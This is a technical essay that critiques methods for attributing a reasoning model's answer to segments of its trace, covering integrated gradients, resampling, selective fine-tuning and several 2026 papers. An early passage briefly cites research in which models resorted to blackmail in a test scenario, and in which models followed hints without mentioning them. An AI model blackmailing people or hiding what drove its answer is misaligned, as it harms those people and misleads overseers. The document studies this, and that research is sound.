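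Resampling requires generating a lot of text. If a continuation is on average half as long as the trace, the 14,400 continuations for one trace come to about 30 million tokens. Using 30 segments instead of 144 sentences would reduce the total to about 6 million. Small effects are also hard to detect in a single trace. With 100 continuations on each side and a success rate near one half, the difference has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and discarding similar replacements makes that error larger.

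The choice of replacement matters too. Macar and colleagues tried to steer models away from blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by people or taken from other traces had effects close to zero. The effects were much larger when the researchers resampled until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning. In the blackmail scenario, sentences from outside sources left the surrounding text essentially unchanged about a quarter of the time, compared with 11% for the model's own. A segment could therefore look unimportant because the model ignored an unnatural replacement.

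The regenerated text can also repeat the idea that was removed. In the blackmail scenarios, ordinary resampling gave roughly the same importance to every type of sentence. Planning sentences stood out only when Macar and colleagues restricted the comparison to continuations in which the original idea never came back. A small regeneration effect may mean that the answer didn't depend on the idea, or that the model soon generated the same idea again.

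Macar and colleagues also showed that later text can preserve an influence after its source is removed. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each question, they took a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it, placed its opening sentences after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had changed many small choices in the text, and the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often, for example, when it had seen a hint.

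Drawing new continuations can also mislead when we want to explain a single run. Suppose a run succeeded, but from a certain segment onwards the model succeeds half the time whatever that segment contains. If we replace the segment and draw new continuations, the success rate is 0.5. The original run scores 1, so the segment appears to have contributed 0.5 although it had no effect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes a case in which fresh randomness makes an irrelevant step look exactly like a decisive one.

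One solution is to reuse the random draws of the original run, so that a segment with no influence leaves the outcome unchanged. But a decisive step can then also score zero on some runs (10% of them in the paper's example). Another solution is the regeneration effect, which averages over new continuations on both sides of the comparison. It measures the segment's average effect, but is less informative about what happened in the particular run.

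### Carrying the outcome back through sampled text

Gradients can include the writing effect, but not by differentiating through one fixed trace. The difficulty is that a program picks each token at random, and we can't differentiate a random pick. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, gets around this with policy gradients. They rely on the fact that the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. If we treat the segment $s$ as a vector of embeddings, this gives

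$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial s} = \sum_r P(r \mid s)\, \frac{\partial A(s, r)}{\partial s} + \sum_r P(r \mid s)\, A(s, r)\, \frac{\partial \log P(r \mid s)}{\partial s}$$

Both sums are averages over continuations that the model writes, so we can estimate them by sampling. The sum on the left averages the gradient that integrated gradients uses. The sum on the right adds what is missing from that gradient, which is credit for whatever made a continuation more likely when that continuation leads to the correct answer.

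In the base-16 example, suppose the probability of the conversion rises evenly from 0.10 to 0.80 as we fade in the proposal. We keep the answer probabilities at 0.96 after the conversion and 0.04 after the recount to isolate the writing effect. The right-hand sum is then $0.70 \times 0.96 - 0.70 \times 0.04 = 0.644$ at every point on the path. This equals the writing part that the fixed trace leaves out.

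*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines policy gradients with integration along a path, in a method called integrated policy gradients. The method scores parts of the model, not parts of the text. These parts are either neurons or features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks internal states into pieces that are easier to interpret. The model writes several solutions, and each gets a reward for correctness. The path goes from zero activation to the real activation in 10 steps. In the exact version, the signed scores sum to the normal model's expected reward minus its expected reward at the baseline, so completeness applies to the outcome of the whole process.

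They compared their method with ordinary integrated gradients computed on fixed solutions. As a reference, they switched off random groups of neurons while the model wrote, and noted which groups lowered its accuracy most. They then checked how many of these neurons each method ranked among its top 5%:

| Model | Random choice | Integrated gradients | Integrated policy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
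| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 6.4% | 9.1% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.4% | 6.6% | 24.6% |

The DeepSeek model wrote about 4,000 tokens per solution and the Qwen model about 550. On the longer solutions, ordinary integrated gradients did no better than chance. We would expect this if neurons matter mainly through the text they lead the model to write. The comparison is imperfect because integrated gradients targeted the log-probability of the answer tokens, while the other method used a reward for the outcome. Even the better method missed roughly 70% or more of the reference neurons.

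Li and colleagues also strengthened the neurons that each method ranked highest. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, this raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 63.0% to 64.4% with integrated gradients and to 65.8% with integrated policy gradients. So the fixed-solution scores were of some use, even though they matched the reference poorly.

Computing the scores for the Qwen model took only two hours on one GPU, but the result is a ranking of neurons averaged over many questions rather than an explanation of one trace.

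The same formula could score segments, but it would have to score each one separately, whereas ordinary integrated gradients score a whole trace at once. Measuring how a segment affects what the model writes later requires letting the model replace the later text, so each segment needs its own continuations. With 10 steps and five continuations per step, 30 segments would need 1,500 continuations, half as many as resampling 100 times at each segment. However, the model would write most of them after reading a partly faded segment, and policy gradient estimates from so few samples are likely to be noisy. Resampling compares real segments with real replacements, so it is probably better for whole segments, unless someone also needs scores for the tokens inside them.

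## Do the selected segments matter for the answer?

Segments with high integrated gradients scores may tend to be the ones that matter for the text that follows, even though scores computed on a finished trace don't measure how a segment changes that text. Wang and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that their scores pick out useful text. They compared the segments their rule selects with the ones it leaves out, and they trained models on the selected segments to see whether the models got better at solving problems.

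### What the rule selects

Wang and colleagues found that 30% to 40% of the segments held 80% of the strength in both correct and incorrect traces from the 7B model, so this concentration can't be used to tell good reasoning from bad. The figures come from only the shortest correct and shortest incorrect trace for each problem, and longer traces are probably more repetitive.

In the correct traces, when the model had to answer after each segment, the answer probability rose more after selected segments than after unselected ones. Unselected segments were more likely to repeat earlier text almost word for word. They were also more likely to stop partway through a thought that later text doesn't take up. Another model, Qwen3-8B, classified 49% of the unselected segments as unfinished in this way, compared with 26% of the selected ones. The selection rule therefore seems to filter out repetitive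 and unfinished text, though not all of it.

Length may explain part of this, because attribution strength favours long segments and a segment that breaks off is likely to be short. Selecting the longest segments, which requires no gradients, might also avoid most of the broken-off ones. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with this rule.

The paper also locates the first segment in each trace that derives the correct answer. Of the selected segments, 40% come after that point, and the paper concludes that checks and alternative solutions can still play a crucial role once the model has the answer. But 57% of the unselected segments come before that point, so at most 43% come after it. The rule therefore selects late segments at almost the same rate as early ones. This could mean that late checks matter as much as early reasoning, or that integrated gradients give credit to restatements,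 as in the example of the derivation and its restatement.

### Checking the scores with sequential appending

The comparison of answer probabilities uses sequential appending, the test that Wang and colleagues had rejected. If the selected segments had done worse on it, Wang and colleagues could have attributed that result to the test.

Although sequential appending misses indirect contributions, a segment that raises the answer probability a lot has normally brought the model closer to the answer. A test that overlooks some useful segments can still show that one group contains more useful segments than another. The result is therefore evidence that the rule finds segments with direct effects, but not that it finds indirect contributions, which were the reason for using integrated gradients.

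The size of the difference also depends on how the thresholds are set. Wang and colleagues set the thresholds for the first comparison by intuition. They then chose the strength threshold for training largely because it maximised the difference in probability gains between selected and unselected segments, so the difference at that threshold isn't independent evidence that the selected segments matter.

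A more direct test would compare the answer after removing all the selected segments from a trace with the answer after removing only the unselected ones. Removing segments as a group would also reduce the redundancy problem, because a selected derivation would be removed along with any selected restatement of it. Wang and colleagues moved on to training without running this test.

### Training on the selected segments

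In selective fine-tuning, the model reads the whole trace, but only the tokens in selected segments count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_t I(o_t)} \sum_t I(o_t) \log P(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $I(o_t)$ is 1 if token $o_t$ belongs to a selected segment and 0 if it doesn't. If the rule selected everything in the hall example except the wrong attempt, the model would learn to write the correction after reading the attempt, but it wouldn't learn to write the attempt. The loss averages over only the tokens in selected segments, which are a little under half of the total, so each one counts about twice as much as in ordinary training.

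Wang and colleagues trained three main models on traces for the 817 LIMO problems, and later added a Llama model to check that the method works outside the Qwen family. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for seven passes on the full traces, then for four passes with the loss computed only on the selected segments. They trained its comparison model on the same schedule, but with full traces throughout.

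They tested the models on six benchmarks. MATH-500, AMC23 and AIME24 contain the same general kind of mathematics problems as the training data. AMC23 and AIME24 come from American school competitions and have only 40 and 30 problems, respectively. GPQA-Diamond, Minerva and OlympiadBench test whether the gains carry over to less similar questions, including graduate-level science. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six benchmark scores, so the 30 problems in AIME24 count as much as the 500 in MATH-500.

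Wang and colleagues tested each model with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and with sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Each model answered each problem once with greedy decoding. With sampling, it answered each problem 32 times on the two small benchmarks and six times on the others, and they averaged the share of correct answers.

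| Model | Greedy accuracy, full → selected | Change in length | Sampled accuracy, full → selected | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.8 → 46.9 | −18.2% | 50.9 → 51.7 | −6.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.1 → 64.5 | −12.3% | 65.5 → 65.8 | −2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2 → 45.6 | −4.5% | 43.4 → 45.0 | −7.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.4 → 33.8 | −8.4% | 33.0 → 33.5 | −2.6% |

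The paper's introduction reports an improvement of "up to 4.7%", which is a relative gain. The 1.5B model's greedy accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points from 44.8%, a relative increase of 4.7%. Its sampled accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Ordinary fine-tuning had already raised the same model's accuracy from 36.7% to 44.8% with greedy decoding and from 49.5% to 50.9% with sampling.

### How much of the gain is noise?

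With greedy decoding, the 1.5B model solved four more problems on AIME24, raising its score from 26.7 to 40.0, and four fewer on AMC23, lowering its score from 70.0 to 60.0. Because the benchmarks have equal weight in the overall average, the AIME24 gain adds 2.2 points and the AMC23 loss subtracts 1.7. With sampling, both scores rise by about one point.

Swings of this size are common. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists AIME24 scores for the original 1.5B model that range from 18.3 to 36.7 depending only on the random seed. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds across nine small reasoning models, with the largest on AIME24 and AMC23. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. The 32 samples per problem meet that standard, unlike a single greedy run.

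Results can vary even under greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the trace then changes. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the original 7B model greedily on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, its AIME24 accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across these combinations. That variation alone would give the difference between two six-benchmark averages a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, close to the 7B model's greedy gain of 2.4 points.

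Wang and colleagues also report different scores for what looks like the same baseline, the 1.5B model trained on full traces. It scores 44.8 with greedy decoding and 50.9 with sampling in their main results, but 43.5 and 50.7 in their comparison of pruning methods. They don't explain the difference. If these are two runs of the same experiment, greedy accuracy changed by 1.3 points with no change of method.

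Under greedy decoding, the 1.5B model also improved on all four benchmarks other than AIME24 and AMC23, by 2.3 points on average, so a few competition problems don't account for the whole gain.

The sampled gains are smaller but easier to trust. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that 64 samples per question reproduce published scores for such models to within about one point, while scores from 16 or fewer samples can differ by more than three. If each of the six scores in an average has a standard error of one point, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.6. The 1.5B model's gain of 0.8 is then inconclusive, and the 7B model's gain of 0.3 could easily be chance. But all four models improved, by 0.8 on average with a standard error of about 0.3, so a small real gain is likely. This estimate leaves out variation between training runs.

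### Why greedy decoding shows more

Wang and colleagues suggest that the gains look smaller under sampling because randomness smooths out the advantages of training. Another possible reason is that reasoning models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the token limit, and greedy decoding makes this worse. In *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026), an R1-Distill model's outputs ran to roughly the token limit on 9.2% of 500 problems with greedy decoding and 3.2% with sampling. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that the 1.5B model looped more than larger models in the same family.

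The 1.5B model's results fit this explanation well:

| Training | Greedy length in tokens | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,244 | 36.7 | 49.5 |
| Full traces | 16,520 | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected segments | 13,506 | 46.9 | 51.7 |
| Selected segments, cut at the original *Retro-Search* phrases | 12,646 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

As the greedy outputs get shorter, greedy accuracy catches up with sampled accuracy, which hardly changes. The finer cuts in the last row raised greedy accuracy by 4.6 points, more than twice the gain from selecting segments in the first place, while sampled accuracy fell by 0.2. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to more precise selection, since the stronger models that wrote these traces use little meaningless filler. But more precise selection should have raised sampled accuracy too.

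By a rough calculation, loops could account for all the tokens saved. If an ordinary answer takes 10,000 tokens and a loop runs to the limit of 32,768, avoiding a loop on 13 of every 100 problems would shorten the average output by about 3,000 tokens, which is the difference between full traces and selected segments. Counting the outputs that reached the limit would show whether loops explain the savings.

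Not training on repetitive text could plausibly make the model loop less. That would improve how the model writes, but it would be little evidence about which segments contribute to the answer. The benefit would also be smaller in practice, because people usually run these models with sampling, which makes loops less common.

### Which part of the rule helps?

Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5B model with several other ways of choosing which tokens count towards the loss. The remaining tokens always stayed in the trace as context.

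| What counts towards the loss | Greedy accuracy | Greedy length | Sampled accuracy | Sampled length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 44.8 | 16,520 | 50.9 | 10,043 |
| Random third of segments | 45.1 | 15,138 | 50.8 | 10,117 |
| Segments that raise the answer probability | 44.7 | 15,479 | 50.3 | 9,856 |
| Segments whose removal makes the trace less predictable | 44.7 | 14,973 | 50.2 | 9,816 |
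| Segments with high entropy | 44.5 | 16,288 | 51.2 | 10,148 |
| Everything up to the first correct solution | 46.2 | 15,238 | 51.0 | 9,492 |
| Tokens with the highest signed scores | 45.2 | 14,747 | 50.3 | 9,876 |
| Tokens with the highest absolute scores | 46.1 | 14,612 | 50.8 | 9,495 |
| Segments chosen by strength alone | 46.9 | 14,715 | 51.4 | 9,466 |
| Segments chosen by strength and consistency | 46.9 | 13,506 | 51.7 | 9,388 |

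Random selection did about as well as full traces, so masking text alone is not enough to improve accuracy. The best evidence that the scores contain useful information is that the full rule beat random selection by 1.8 points with greedy decoding and 0.9 with sampling. The comparison isn't quite even, because the rule selects longer segments, which give the model more text to learn from. But *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) found that the choice of text can matter a lot in another selective method. Masking a random 10% of tokens gave Qwen3-4B an accuracy of 35.0 on AIME problems, compared with 45.7 when the method chose which tokens to mask.

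The limit on direction consistency had a smaller effect. It left greedy accuracy unchanged, shortened greedy outputs by 8%, and raised sampled accuracy by 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues can fairly reply that a filter for superficial explanations should remove text without reducing accuracy. But they chose among limits of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 by taking the one with the best sampled accuracy after training, so the 0.3-point gain could come from that choice. The results don't show that mixed signs identify reflection.

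When the units were tokens, absolute scores did better than signed scores by 0.9 points with greedy decoding and 0.5 with sampling. These differences are small, but they are consistent with the decision to ignore the sign.

Among the rival rules, training on everything up to the first correct solution came closest to Wang and colleagues' rule, scoring 0.7 points lower under both kinds of decoding. They take this gap as a sign that later checks and alternative solutions are worth learning. But their rule also masks wasteful segments before the first solution, which could explain the gap equally well. Training on the later segments while keeping everything before the solution would separate the two explanations.

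Wang and colleagues found that their selected segments have lower entropy than the rest, meaning the model is less uncertain about the next token in them. The rival rule prefers segments with high entropy. The two rules have apparently opposite preferences, but their sampled accuracies differed by half a point, so sampled accuracy may not depend much on which segments the model learns from.

It also suggests a low-compute rule that they did not try, which is to keep the segments the model finds most predictable. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, deleted the least predictable steps from traces and trained a 32B model on the rest. Its average score rose from 73.5 to 74.4. Another missing comparison is with plain gradients, which would take one gradient computation per trace instead of 50. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and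 Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that plain gradients do almost as well as integrated gradients on a related task.

### The first and last segments

Wang and colleagues added the first and last segments of every trace to the training text under their own selection rule and all the rival rules. This is sensible in practice, but the experiment therefore didn't test whether integrated gradients correctly measure the contribution of the opening set-up, their main example of an indirect contribution.

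It also weakens their explanation of why training on segments that raise the answer probability worked badly. They say this selection rule ignores indirect contributions, but the opening segment was in the training text anyway, so the problem could only have affected later segments. The rule also selected just 24% of segments and, unlike the entropy and perplexity rules, had no threshold adjusted to select as much text as the main rule. It may have done badly partly because the model had less text to learn from.

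The beginning and end of a trace may be valuable in themselves. Hwang and colleagues cut the middle out of 1,000 reasoning traces, keeping 200 steps from the beginning and end, and trained the same 32B model on the shortened traces. It averaged 75.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 73.5 when trained on full traces and 70.9 when trained on randomly chosen steps. The three training sets ranked in the same order for an 8B model. Selecting steps by position alone improved on full traces by about as much as integrated gradients did, although the models and benchmarks differ.

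Every method, including random selection, included the first and last segments, so those segments can't explain why random selection scored lower than integrated gradients. The middle segments that integrated gradients chose probably did help. Training only on the first and last segments would show how much the middle ones added.

### Deleting segments instead of masking them

Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the unselected segments, since shorter traces take less compute to train on. They adjusted the thresholds to remove nearly 30% of the tokens. The 1.5B model trained on these shortened traces had a sampled accuracy of 49.2, compared with 50.7 for full traces in the same comparison, and its sampled outputs were 24% shorter. With greedy decoding it scored 43.9, between the two full-trace baselines.

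Other deletion rules lost more accuracy under sampling. Deleting everything after the first correct solution gave 47.2, and keeping only segments that raise the answer probability gave 44.5. The first rule still had the best greedy accuracy, at 45.2, perhaps because it leaves an unbroken piece of reasoning.

Deleting the unselected segments made results worse, which suggests that some of them matter, at least as context. A correction is hard to learn from when the mistake it corrects is missing. Masking avoids this problem and works better than deletion, which is a good argument for selective fine-tuning, whatever rule chooses the segments.

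### From better training to attribution

A segment can be good training text without contributing to the answer in its own trace, since it might show a useful habit or be easy to imitate. A segment can also contribute to the answer but add little as training text, because a model gains little from learning to write a calculation it already does well. Wang and colleagues describe masking as a form of regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting uninformative text too closely. Masking can have this benefit even if the scores don't correctly measure how much each segment contributed to the answer.

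The two kinds of evidence are also in tension. The trace analysis treats a larger rise in answer probability as a sign that a segment matters, but in the training test, choosing segments by that rise did no better than choosing at random. If training results are a good measure of contribution, the rise in answer probability is a poor one, and the trace analysis is much weaker evidence. Both results could hold if segments that raise the answer probability do matter but a model also needs to learn from the indirect ones. This explanation is consistent with the numbers, but the experiments don't identify which of the extra segments made the difference.

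None of this is a serious objection for someone who only wants better training data, because the scores need only help the model reach better accuracy with shorter outputs. The training test also has an advantage over the trace analysis, because the trained model writes its own traces, and a segment that teaches it to plan well can improve everything it writes afterwards. But the test doesn't show that the scores caught most of the segments that steer later text. Training on the selected segments didn't lower accuracy, but neither, noticeably, did training on randomly selected ones, even though random selection leaves out about two-thirds of the segments, presumably including many that steer later text.

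## How do the scores compare with those of other attribution methods?

To find out whether integrated gradients measure a segment's contribution better than a method that takes less compute, we need to score the same traces with several methods and check the scores against a separate test. We can't learn this from training results. In the closest such comparison, integrated gradients did only slightly better than a single gradient. The papers behind several other recent methods for reasoning models don't include integrated gradients as a baseline.

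### Searching for the fewest steps that give the answer

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) search each trace for a small set of steps from which the model can still answer correctly. Each step is about a sentence long, and the set must meet two conditions:

- Sufficiency. When the model reads only the question and these steps, it answers correctly at least four times out of five.
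- Attainability. The steps are text that the model could plausibly have written after the question. This measure is 1 if the model finds the steps as predictable as the full trace and 0 if it finds them as surprising as the bare answer. It must be at least 0.8.

Without the second condition, the single line "the answer is 399" would be the best set. Nikankin and colleagues also delete steps that state the answer or are sufficient on their own. They then cut each trace at the earliest point where the text so far meets both conditions, which leaves between a third and two-thirds of it on average.

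The search then uses gradients to decide which steps to try removing. For each pair of steps, it adds up the probabilities of the later step's tokens and measures the size of the gradient of that sum with respect to the earlier step's embeddings. Starting from the last step, the search keeps the steps that most influence that step, then the steps that most influence those, and so on. Finally, it tries removing the remaining steps one at a time, beginning with the least influential, and puts a step back if the set no longer meets the conditions without it.

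For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, different ways of choosing steps gave these results:

| Basis for choosing steps | Average share of steps in the final set |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 26.1% |
| Plain gradient | 27.8% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% |
| Random order | 30.0% |
| Ranking by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reads the trace | 41.6% |

The traces had roughly 43 steps before shortening, so integrated gradients left about 11 steps, plain gradients 12 and random removal 13. The averages cover 121 traces with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so the 1.7-point difference between integrated gradients and plain gradients could be due to chance. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the improvement didn't justify the much greater computation, and used plain gradients for the rest of their work.

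Random order generally came close to plain gradients. Across five models and two datasets, plain gradients gave a smaller set in nine of ten cases, by 1.7 to 4.0 points, and random order gave a smaller set in the other. One reason is that the search checks every removal by running the model, which limits the effect of a poor ranking. The ranking still matters somewhat, because Gemini's choices led to larger sets than random order in all ten cases.

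The paper also reports on small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal states whether a step was important. Their accuracy was about 80%, and they did about as well when the labels came from random removal. Most of the information about importance therefore seems to come from removing steps and running the model, with little from the gradients.

This is a weak test of Wang and colleagues' method. It used only five points on the path instead of 50, and five points gave a sum of 0.8 instead of 1 even for the simple one-input function described earlier. The baseline was the average embedding of the trace's tokens instead of padding, and the scores measured the influence of one step on another, not on the correct answer. Most importantly, the search ran on traces without answer-stating steps or later checks. Integrated gradients should have the clearest advantage over leave-one-out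 when traces contain such repetition.

Another experiment in the paper supports the case against leave-one-out. Nikankin and colleagues altered one step at a time by deleting it, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it or replacing its internal states with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these had a meaningful effect on how often the model answered correctly, which they attribute to redundancy. But they deal with redundancy by removing many steps from the same trace, which doesn't require interpolating between words.

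### Masking one token or adding noise to all of them

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAR, a reinforcement learning method that uses token scores to give more credit to tokens that affect the answer. GRPO, a common training method, gives every token in a response the same credit, based on how the response's reward compares with those of the model's other responses to the same problem.

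OAR has two versions. OAR-P replaces one token at a time with padding and measures how far the model's distribution over answers moves:

$$I_t = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P \,\|\, P^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $P$ is the original distribution, $P^{(t)}$ is the distribution with token $t$ masked, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. This is leave-one-out applied to tokens, except that it measures any change in the answer distribution, not just a drop in the probability of the correct answer.

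OAR-G needs only one backward pass. It adds a little random noise to every embedding and takes the gradient of the KL divergence between the original and the noisy answer distributions. Without the noise, the two distributions would be identical and the gradient would be zero. A token's score is the absolute value of its gradient multiplied by its embedding.

Li and colleagues checked the scores with a small regeneration experiment. They replaced one token in a correct solution with the model's second choice at that point and let the model write the rest again. If the new answer was wrong, they counted the token as causal. They did this for 500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B and measured what share of the causal tokens each method ranked near the top. OAR-P found the most at every cut-off, followed by OAR-G. Both did substantially better than ranking tokens by entropy.

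So scores computed on a finished text can help predict what happens when the model regenerates the later text. This is encouraging for integrated gradients, although the comparison did not include them. But the solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long, much shorter than typical reasoning traces, and some causal tokens may have been easy to find. For example, changing a digit in the last calculation is likely to affect both the fixed-text score and the regenerated answer.

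The training results also favoured OAR. These are average accuracies on mathematics benchmarks:

| Credit for each token | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

On all three models, OAR-G, which uses a rough gradient score, came within half a point of OAR-P, which masks each token. Training with OAR-G took 1.4 times as long as with GRPO, compared with 4.2 times for OAR-P.

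Li and colleagues found fewer causal tokens when they scored tokens by the fall in the log-likelihood of the model's answer than when they used the answer distribution. They suggest that a single number doesn't reflect changes elsewhere in the distribution. Integrated gradients also explain a single number, so they may have the same weakness.

### How much the baseline matters with one gradient

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use an even closer relative of integrated gradients. They start from a reward model, a network that judges each step of a solution, and estimate how much its judgement would change if padding replaced a token:

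$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} R \cdot (e_i - e_{\varnothing})$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $e_{\varnothing}$ is the padding embedding. This is the formula for integrated gradients with $m = 1$, which uses only the gradient at the real input. Gradient × input is the same calculation with a baseline of zero.

Using these scores to divide each step's reward among its tokens raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 50.6 to 53.8. But the gain depended on the baseline. Accuracy was 52.5 with the average embedding of the vocabulary, 51.4 with a zero vector, and 50.3 with the marker that ends a model's turn. Wu and colleagues suggest that the reward model associates this marker with a complete response, so inserting the marker adds information instead of removing it.

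These results give some support to Wang and colleagues' choice of padding, although a reward model's padding token may behave differently from a reasoning model's. They also support ignoring the sign, since a version that used signed scores reached only 52.6.

### Removing a unit and measuring everything after it

AttriCoT, a method from Wei and colleagues, removes one unit of the question or trace at a time, runs the model on the remaining text, and records the average log-probability per token of each later unit. Each run therefore measures the removed unit's effect on all later text, not only on the answer.

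AttriCoT then fits the linear model mentioned earlier, in which removing a unit lowers the log-probability by a fixed amount. By default, the method removes only one unit at a time, so without a penalty on large coefficients, each fitted amount equals that unit's leave-one-out score. The linear model matters only when the data include removals of more than one unit.

Wei and colleagues evaluated the scores with a deletion test. They removed the highest-ranked units first, up to 20% of the units before the target, and plotted how far the target's log-probability fell. The area under this curve is the result, and a larger area is better. They compared AttriCoT with the masking method from *Thought Anchors*, which blocks later tokens from attending to a sentence:

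| Model | GSM8K: AttriCoT | GSM8K: masking | ZebraLogic: AttriCoT | ZebraLogic: masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 277.1 | 273.7 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 347.6 | 335.3 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 174.2 | 173.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 291.7 | 292.4 |

AttriCoT won 19 of the 20 comparisons across five datasets, although the methods nearly tied on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Asking a language model to rank the units by reading them gave much worse results. The baselines did not include integrated gradients.

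This test closely resembles AttriCoT's leave-one-out method, which ranks units by how far the log-probability falls when each one is removed. The first point on the curve is how far it falls when the top-ranked unit is removed, so no other ranking can beat leave-one-out there. Attention masking is at a disadvantage because it ranks sentences by how much they change the model's predictions in any direction. Later points on the curve are more informative because they depend on removing several units together.

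### Dividing a finite change exactly

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has more in common with integrated gradients. It keeps the model's response fixed and runs the model twice, once with the real prompt and once with the prompt tokens under study replaced by an end-of-text marker. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among the replaced tokens.

To do this, it replaces the gradient of each operation in the network with a secant slope, which is the change in the operation's output divided by the change in its input. In the earlier example, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises by 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, so the secant slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the change in $x$ gives a score of 1. Integrated gradients give the same score but have to average gradients along the line from 0 to 2.

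For a product of two quantities $u$ and $v$, DeltaTrace uses their averages over the two runs:

$$\Delta(uv) = \bar v\, \Delta u + \bar u\, \Delta v$$

The attention mechanism multiplies attention weights by vectors from earlier tokens, so this rule divides each change between the weights and the vectors. Similar rules cover the network's other operations. Each rule accounts for the whole change, so the signed scores sum to the difference between the two runs, without the error that comes from using a finite number of steps. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

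The disadvantage is that DeltaTrace's scores depend on how the network carries out a calculation. In the earlier example of a set-up (A), a derivation (B) and a restatement (C), the answer probability is $0.1 + 0.8(ab + c - abc)$. If a network computes $abc$ by multiplying $a$ and $b$ first, DeltaTrace's rules give 0.2 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.4 to C. If it multiplies $b$ and $c$ first, they give 0 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.6 to C. The two networks have the same output for every input, so the method violates implementation invariance. Integrated gradients give 0.133, 0.133 and 0.533 in both cases.

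Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on prompt tokens, not segments of a trace. Their deletion test masks tokens in 20 steps, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures the area under the curve of the response's remaining score. Lower values are better because the response's score should fall early.

| Model | Dataset | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 |
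| Qwen3-8B | MorehopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MATH | 0.378 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | MorehopQA | 0.209 | 0.143 |

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks, with large improvements on reasoning problems. The paper discusses integrated gradients as related work but does not test them, even though they would divide the same total as DeltaTrace if both methods used the same marker as the baseline.

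### What deletion tests reward

DeltaTrace's deletion test replaces tokens with the same end-of-text marker that the method uses to define its scores. DeltaTrace's scores therefore measure the effect of the same replacement that the test makes, while FlashTrace never compares the prompt with a masked version. A fairer test would also delete the tokens outright or replace them with something else, and check whether the ranking of methods stayed the same.

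Leave-one-out doesn't always do better on deletion tests, though. In the example with A, B and C, it gives all three segments a score of zero, which leaves the order of deletion undetermined. In a third of the possible orders, the restatement is deleted last and the answer probability stays at 0.9 until nothing is left. Integrated gradients rank the restatement first. Deleting it has no effect, but deleting either of the others next lowers the probability to 0.1, which is the fastest possible fall.

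If the restatement has almost no effect until it is nearly complete, as in the version with $c^{10}$, integrated gradients rank it last and do as badly as possible. A deletion test can therefore detect errors that come from the points between words, which makes it useful for testing integrated gradients on real traces, particularly if it removes whole segments in combination.

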